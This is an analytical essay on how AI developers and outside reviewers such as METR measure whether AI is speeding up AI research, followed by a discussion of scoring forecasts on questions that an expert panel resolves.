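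The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

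The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes an acceleration level, which a model reaches if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The framework does not specify how much faster. A separate level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar total cost.

These definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Suppose a company's progress runs at 2.5 times its old pace and AI caused half of the increase. Without AI, the company would have progressed at 1.75 times its old pace, so the speed-up factor is 2.5/1.75, or about 1.4. The answer would be "no" under both Anthropic's acceleration test and OpenAI's fifth-of-the-time test, but Google DeepMind could reasonably answer "yes".

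Each company decides for itself whether its systems have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Outsiders mostly see a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models. *Section 2*, a summary of part of one Anthropic system card, explains that the company's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

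### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR later criticised the survey questions in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked like a unanimous "no".

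Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but asking only the people with worrying answers to reconsider can only make the result less worrying.

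Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The small sample was a separate problem. If one in ten researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field. But it objected that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing, because research could go much faster without any employee being replaceable if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction.

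### From faster employees to a faster company

The February survey also asked employees how much more productive they felt. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In an interview the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%.

The gap between staff estimates and the company's own assessment then widened. In March, according to gentic.news, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Yet in April Anthropic said its acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

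Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the fourfold figure could mean. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could fit four hours of work into every hour. Few respondents are likely to have had such a strict comparison in mind.

Even a true fourfold gain for each researcher would not make the company four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

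speed-up of the company = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

AI's contribution is the first term alone, since extra computing power does not count towards the threshold.

| Speed-up of each researcher | Speed-up of the company |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.9 |

By this formula, the March survey would have put Anthropic just over its threshold. Anthropic must have discounted what its staff reported or given researchers' time less weight. With an exponent below 0.5 instead of 0.55, a fourfold gain would produce less than a twofold speedup. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to settle this. Other bottlenecks can also slow the company's research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint.

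By October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, but the pattern is still informative. Staff estimates rose from 2 times to 12 times in eight months. By Greenblatt's formula, that rise alone would have made Anthropic about 2.7 times as fast as in February, but METR put its pace in October at only about twice what it had been before October 2025.

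### The determinations from September to November

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that the model was far from substituting for researchers. Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with this.

The measured speed-up was already approaching a factor of two. thezvi reports that the same system card put it at 1.5 or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

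METR's figure compares how fast Anthropic's benchmark index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR explains the lower figure by saying that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

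METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so the speed-up factor from AI is 2/1.2, or about 1.67. With AI's share held at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies a factor of about 1.2 to 2.1 from AI. For AI alone to reach the threshold of a doubling, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

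Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the announcement, it wrote that this model had not met the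 threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Looking ahead is reasonable because nobody can observe that a doubling is sustained until it has lasted for some time, and a warning that waits for this comes late. But the November determination is partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace than a measurement would be.

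### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or rely on a project record that Claude wrote and that overstates Claude's role. If the same rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of human-led work all along, the index could not have been below 1% in February. A constant bias of that kind therefore can't explain the rise, but a new rater or a change in how staff record their work might. Anthropic could check this by having people outside the company rate a random sample from both months without knowing the dates or the model's ratings.

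Even an accurate index would not measure the pace of research. Suppose a laboratory's staff lead 100 projects, and Claude then leads 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 35/135, or 26%, yet the original 100 projects go no faster. If the extra projects are worth little, research has hardly sped up. If Claude instead took over the most important quarter of the original projects and finished them in a day, the index would be about the same.

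Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projects far ahead from only half a year of growth, and the last quarter of the work may be much harder to hand over than the first.

### Kwa's argument from merged code

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code in *When AI builds itself*. Kwa uses that figure to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the code is as good and concise as before, that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and that AI helps only with coding.

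In his simplest model, research output is

Y = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, output grows by U = M^β. With β at one half and *M* at 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on it. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, *U* would be exactly 2.

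This model also fixes how easily code can replace other work. Kwa relaxes that with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the quantity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Let *g* be how many times faster researchers code per hour. If they divide their time in the best way, then

U = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)).

Code output rises by *g* times the change in coding time. Substituting the best division of time gives

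M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Since *M* is known to be 8, each value of σ implies one value of *g* and one of *U*:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much in less time, and they spend the hours saved on other things. If it is a good substitute, they code most of the day and need a smaller speed-up per hour. The two effects almost cancel because the eightfold rise in code happens to be close to a particular value. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of *U* is proportional to −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. The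 last column would have varied more if the rise in code had been very different.

Amdahl's law, the formula for bottlenecks in research, is the case where σ is zero. Code and other work then have to grow together, so if β is one half, code output can at most double. An eightfold rise exceeds that limit, so researchers changed what they do as well as how fast they do it.

Kwa also tries assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the range to between 2.33 and 2.66. His most serious worry is that AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the 8-fold rise by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the researcher's speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write barely useful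 code, or write code because AI has made coding more fun.

Kwa nevertheless thinks the true figure is probably above two, around 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush also finds a doubling plausible, but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simplest model then gives a speed-up of only 1.6.

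Rush's objection seems right about the strength of the evidence. The economic model's results change little with σ, but σ was never the main uncertainty. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by having programmers judge how much of a random sample of its new code is useful.

Kwa's conclusion is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April, because a 2.5-fold speed-up for each researcher is about a 1.7-fold speed-up for the company by Greenblatt's formula. He finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because computing power is growing as well. If computing power rose eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, progress would be about five times as fast before the threshold was crossed.

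### Public data and feedback loops

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads the public data as showing no growing acceleration. He and METR disagree partly about which models to include. thezvi accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading. Naam could not have used the results for the unreleased models, because METR published them two months after his piece.

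Naam's claim is also slightly different, because progress can speed up without the acceleration growing. If an index rises by 8 points a year and then by 15 points every year after that, its pace has nearly doubled but is now constant. Public data showing a steady pace would therefore count against a runaway process, but would not show that AI had no effect, since progress might have slowed without it.

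METR's *Notes* describe a paper by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) as a model of whether feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

As a simplified example, suppose a one-unit improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement of *k* units, which brings *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is 0.4, the total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 units, and the process dies out. If *k* is one or more, the total has no limit. AI can therefore speed up research a good deal even when *k* is below one, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result.

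| Dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Kwa and Rush on whether researchers are more than twice as fast | Data on how much of the new code is useful |
| Kwa's 2.5 and Anthropic's "well short" of two | A common definition, since one is about researchers and the other about the company |
| Naam and METR on acceleration | Scores of unreleased models, and agreement on whether one lasting rise in pace counts |
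| Cotra's reading of the threshold and Anthropic's system cards | A definition stating whether the test applies to one model or the company's trend, and whether AI must account for the whole doubling |
| How much of the acceleration AI caused | A better estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI |

More data would help least with the last dispute, which is about the counterfactual.

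### Conflicts of interest and outside review

Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much its systems have sped up research. Declaring a threshold crossed invites pressure to slow down and spend more on safeguards. But the company is preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. A prospectus is somewhat more reliable than a system card on this question, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. The risk of a lawsuit gives Anthropic a reason to disclose a threshold it thinks it may have crossed, but less reason to estimate the speed-up precisely.

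METR's reviews are the main outside check. Anthropic could veto publication of the February report, though METR published it without redactions. The later assessment was much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff between mid-August and late October. They also saw scores for unreleased models. METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, which it could lose if they stopped cooperating. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis, so the assessment was not wholly independent of the company.

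METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risk. This is a reasonable argument against full publication, but it doesn't rule out showing the evidence in confidence to a second group of reviewers. A panel with only the public version would largely be judging whether to trust METR, while one with the full report might reach its own estimate of AI's share of the speed-up.

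## What does a forecast mean when a panel's opinion decides it?

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an AI system has a 10% chance of at least doubling the pace of research in some field. A panel will decide the question. The forecaster expects the panel to answer "yes" 80% of the time if the pace really doubled, and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26.

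The organisers will score the forecast against the panel's verdict, so the forecaster should answer 26%, the chance of a "yes" verdict, although the chance of a doubling is only 10%. A "yes" verdict would be right only 31% of the time (0.08/0.26), while a "no" verdict would be right 97% of the time (0.72/0.74).

### From the verdict back to the event

Let *p* be the chance of the event, *s* the chance of a "yes" verdict if it happened and *f* the chance of a "yes" verdict if it didn't. The chance of a "yes" verdict is

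v = p·s + (1 − p)·f, so p = (v − f)/(s − f).

A reader can't work out *p* from the forecast, *v*, without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to judge. A forecast of 26% could come from the forecaster above, who gives a doubling a 10% chance, or from someone who trusts the panel completely and gives a doubling a 26% chance. It could also come from someone who gives a doubling a 32% chance but expects a cautious panel, which would say "yes" 60% of the time after a real doubling and 10% of the time otherwise.

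Scoring rules reward forecasters for predicting the panel's decision. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. If the first forecaster submits 26%, the expected score is 0.192. Submitting 10%, the forecaster's real opinion about research, raises it to 0.218. In a close contest, a forecaster who has read everything the panel members ever published about AI could beat one who understands the field better.

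The panel's reliability also depends on the size of the effect, since large speed-ups are easier to recognise. The figures below are invented, for a threshold of two:

| True speed-up factor | Forecaster's probability | Chance that the panel says "yes" | Contribution to a "yes" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 15% | 35% | 5.25% |
| 2 to 3 | 10% | 65% | 6.5% |
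| Above 3 | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |

The forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of a factor above two, but should forecast a 20% chance that the panel says "yes". If the panel says "yes", it will be right about 56% of the time.

### The LEAP scenario question

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of LEAP, its survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI helps with tasks such as literature reviews, but human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

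The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that such an answer contains no probability. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning.

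The problem is worst when the panel is likely to agree. Suppose a respondent is 60% sure that the rapid scenario will come true, and expects 95% of the panel to choose it if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The mean of this forecast is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59%, but the median is 95%, because the higher share is more likely. The mean is the best answer if the organisers score by squared error, and the median if they score by absolute error. For someone only 40% sure, the mean falls to 41% and the median to 5%.

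According to the blogger titotal, the institute scored this question by squared error, so the best answer was the mean share of the panel that the respondent expected to choose the scenario. That mean equals the respondent's own probability for the scenario only by coincidence. Suppose a respondent is 60% sure of the rapid scenario and expects 60% of the panel to choose it if it comes true and 20% otherwise. That respondent should answer 44%.

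titotal found three different questions in the original report. The main text described the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance that panellists would choose "rapid", and the survey itself asked for the share who would. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%.

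If the report's writers mixed up these questions, many respondents probably did too. The question, with its scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and one forecaster later admitted to Bouchard that he had misread it. He thought he was meant to estimate the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

Bouchard also objected that the first reports left out the words "best match", although a respondent might choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three without expecting everything in it to happen. The institute accepted this quickly. Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that this could push all the answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.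 Only a second version of the question, with a slow scenario that assumed less progress, could show how much the scenarios affected the answers.

The institute asked about the panel's opinion partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. The organisers couldn't then score a direct forecast of AI progress, but they could count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that a group's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. Even if one panellist, Bob, would call any future "rapid", it is still useful to ask him what his colleagues will say. But as titotal pointed out, a single answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecast of 50% could mean Bob thinks that rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognise it, or that the panel will answer at random whatever happens.

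By 2 December the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the 18-question report. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't show which question each respondent had in mind, so the 23% is weak evidence of what experts expect from AI.

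titotal suggests asking for three things separately: the respondent's own probability for each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose a scenario if it really came true. The organisers could score the answers about the panel and publish the respondents' own probabilities alongside them. The institute's later question about AGI asks for the chance that a majority will agree, which is at least clearly a forecast of a verdict.

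### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

An experiment in 2019 tested whether forecasters can predict a judge's opinion. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that before the industrial revolution, Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

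Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of ten claims and gave a first estimate of how likely it was to be true, as a range of values with probabilities. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers randomly chose eight of the claims, and she spent six hours in total researching them. Because the forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, they had a reason to work on all of them. An organiser could use the same method to get forecasts on a hundred claims and pay a judge to check only eight, but the prizes would have to be larger to keep forecasters interested.

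The combined predictions of nineteen forecasters, recruited through forecasting platforms and the effective altruism movement, scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the predictions of a group of online crowdworkers each scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. The forecasters' time cost about 20% more than Van Nostrand's, and they provided about 73% as much information per unit of cost. Most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each claim.

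The comparison with crowdworkers is unfair because the crowdworkers spent less time and didn't know who the judge would be. In two smaller, earlier trial runs, the predictions of Van Nostrand's conclusions were poor. She also read the forecasters' sources and arguments before judging, so the forecasters may have influenced the opinion they were predicting, even though the organisers had removed their conclusions.

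Van Nostrand's conclusions changed little when she reread her notes and gave new estimates a week later, or when she spent three more hours on each of two claims. A panel judging the pace of research may be harder to predict, because its verdict also depends on who persuades whom in the discussion. The experiment measured only how close the forecasters came to Van Nostrand's opinion, so they would still have scored well if a standard history book had misled both them and her.

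### The Bayesian truth serum

Panel members have less reason than forecasters to work hard. The organiser can't pay them for accuracy because nobody will ever know the true speed-up factor, and a flat fee pays the same for a guess as for a careful estimate. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payment schemes that depend only on what people report. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend their use in science, policy or business.

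The simplest payment scheme rewards people whose answers match, which encourages them to guess the popular answer. In Lehmann's example, someone labelling a photograph knows the animal is an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because other people probably won't recognise the species.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a payment that removes the advantage of the popular answer. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. A person who gives answer *k* then gets

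score = ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it, *yⱼ* is the person's own prediction for answer *j*, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30% of a large panel says that an AI system doubled the pace of research, and panelists predicted on average that 20% would say so. Those who answered "yes" score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for their answer, while those who answered "no" score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, even though they are the majority. Someone who predicted 30% scores zero for the prediction, which is the best possible result, and someone who predicted 20% scores −0.03 if α is 1.

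The payment works because each person's opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose that before looking at the records, everyone thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the panel will see a doubling in them. A member who then sees a doubling thinks 60% is more likely and expects 50% of the panel to say "yes". A member who sees none expects 33%. Each side therefore expects its own answer to be more common than the other side predicts. If everyone else is honest, a member who sees a doubling can expect 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for "no".

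This result requires a large panel, a fixed list of answers, members who start with the same beliefs, and honest answers from everyone else. In a panel of five, the share of "yes" answers can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, which is too coarse for the original method. Later versions need only two or three people, but they are usually even harder to explain. Members can also sometimes earn as much or more by agreeing on a dishonest answer.

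Lehmann points out that most experiments on the truth serum didn't really test it. The researchers just told participants that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. The method works rather well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked only what they would give said 77%. When the researchers told a third group that honesty paid, the figure was 47%. In another experiment, participants got no such message but saw their truth serum scores after each question, and over time they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

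Those scores are better evidence for the method, but recognising a name takes no research. A panel member who honestly reports an opinion about a speed-up factor may still have done very little work to form it.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed a simpler way to pay forecasters on questions that nobody can resolve, including questions about the effects of policies. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, their best guess at that team's median should be their best guess at the truth.

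Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can earn just as much without careful work. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They might all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everybody knows that at least one person will always do the work, the prize is large enough, and everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for a speed-up factor, since careful analysts reach different conclusions even from the same data.

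People may also ignore evidence that they think the other team hasn't seen. Suppose each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure document. A team of 50 would miss it 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), but a team of six would miss it 53% of the time. A typical expert panel is small enough for this to matter.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as Covid cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The accuracy and matching groups did about equally well, with median standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), and both were clearly more accurate than the lottery group, at −0.34. On a second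 measure, which used participants' full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

This is the best experimental result for any of these payments, but Lehmann fairly objects that the participants had to match superforecasters, who they had good reason to think were better informed. Two teams of equally uncertain panel members might behave differently.

A second study by Karger and colleagues was closer to what a panel on research pace has to do. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number of Covid deaths in the United States. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 people said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had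 sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade on a future event and are paid once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay people without the outcome ever being known. People report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts 20 reports on average. All but a few participants are then paid an amount that depends on the final prediction.

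If the final prediction is *q* and a participant reported *p*, the score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

If the market closes at 70%, a report of 70% scores −0.61 and a report of 40% scores −0.79. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the final prediction as a reasonable substitute for the truth because the final participant has seen all the earlier reports and so has more information than the others. Scoring earlier participants against it also gives them a reason to be honest. If someone believes that a doubling has a 40% chance, and expects later participants to be honest and interpret evidence in the same way, their best guess at the final prediction is also 40%, because new evidence could raise or lower the estimate but should not change it on average.

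The argument fails if participants expect later participants to be careless or dishonest, because they can then gain by predicting those mistakes. According to Lehmann, honesty is only approximately the best strategy even if everyone else is honest.

Experiments on simpler bets about other people's answers have had mixed results. In a study of peer betting by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, participants had to work out which of two boxes was correct and could do extra unpaid work to get clues. Those who bet on each other's answers did more of this work than people paid a flat fee, but less than people who bet on the correct box. In a separate study, a very similar method, the Bayesian market, didn't make answers more truthful than a flat fee did.

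### Errors that everyone shares

None of these payments can correct an error that the whole panel makes. Suppose the panel members would read the same papers and reach the same opinions whether the true speed-up factor were 1.2 or 2.5. They would submit the same reports in both cases and, since the payments depend only on the reports, earn the same amounts.

The truth serum can help a well-informed minority. If 30% of the panel knows about a change in how journals count results, and knows that most colleagues have missed it, those members can answer honestly without losing money for disagreeing. But honest answers can't reveal a change that nobody on the panel knows about.

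The economics and machine learning experts who forecast the result of METR's 2025 trial were far too optimistic, but reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them because the two groups' average forecasts almost matched. In a self-resolving market on AI and materials science in January 2025, a trader who distrusted the materials laboratory paper, which was later discredited, would probably have lost money unless other traders had come to share those doubts before the market closed.

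The Covid forecasters' combined median forecast, made in early August, was 280,000 deaths in the United States in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 for 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. Karger and colleagues could find these errors only by comparing the forecasts with death counts. No such count is possible for the lives each policy would have saved, so the two teams' forecasts about the policies could be just as wrong, even though they agreed closely.

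A method called choice-matching pays panel members according to a fact that can be checked later. Members could say whether the AI system doubled the pace of research and also predict how many results the field will record next year. Each would earn money for the accuracy of their own prediction and of the predictions made by others who gave the same verdict. This rewards honest verdicts if members think the people who share their view of the system will also predict best.

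The two questions have to be clearly related, though. Lehmann describes a survey in Warsaw that paired support for solar panels with donations for planting trees. Only 54% of people thought the two went together, and 25% thought supporters of one would be less keen on the other. Even a well-matched pair of questions wouldn't settle the verdict, because two people can make the same prediction for next year while disagreeing about how the field would have done without AI.

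### Panel members who also forecast

LEAP panellists predict the panel's verdict and later vote on it. This is efficient, since the people who know a field best are often well suited to both jobs, but it gives them an interest in the verdict. A panellist who forecast a "yes" at 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the panel says "yes" and 0.81 if it says "no".

Self-interested voting is a serious risk for a small resolution council but a minor one for a large survey like LEAP. In a panel of five, if each of the other four members is equally likely to vote either way, they split two to two 37.5% of the time, and the remaining member decides the result. With 300 other members, an exact tie happens less than 5% of the time under the same assumption, and about once in 10,000 times if each has a 60% chance of voting "yes". If the question is about the share of votes, one person in a panel of that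 size can change the result by only a third of a percentage point. Even with no prize at stake, members may vote in line with a forecast they have published to avoid admitting that they were wrong.

Forecasts can also influence the panel. If panel members see that forecasters give a "yes" verdict an 80% chance, they may treat this as evidence and vote "yes". Forecasters who expect this to happen will start predicting each other instead of studying the field. In the 2019 experiment, Van Nostrand recorded her conclusions before she saw the forecasts, and didn't change any of her conclusions afterward. A panel could also record its conclusions before seeing the forecasts.

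The simplest protection for a small panel is to pay members a flat fee and exclude them from prizes on the question they decide. They can still write down a private estimate before they see the evidence, to show the organiser how much it changed their minds. If the organiser needs the same people to forecast and to judge, two panels could each forecast the other's verdict, so no one can improve their score through their own vote. Friends on different panels could still cooperate, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams. Anonymity will be hard to maintain in a small field where everyone knows who the experts are.
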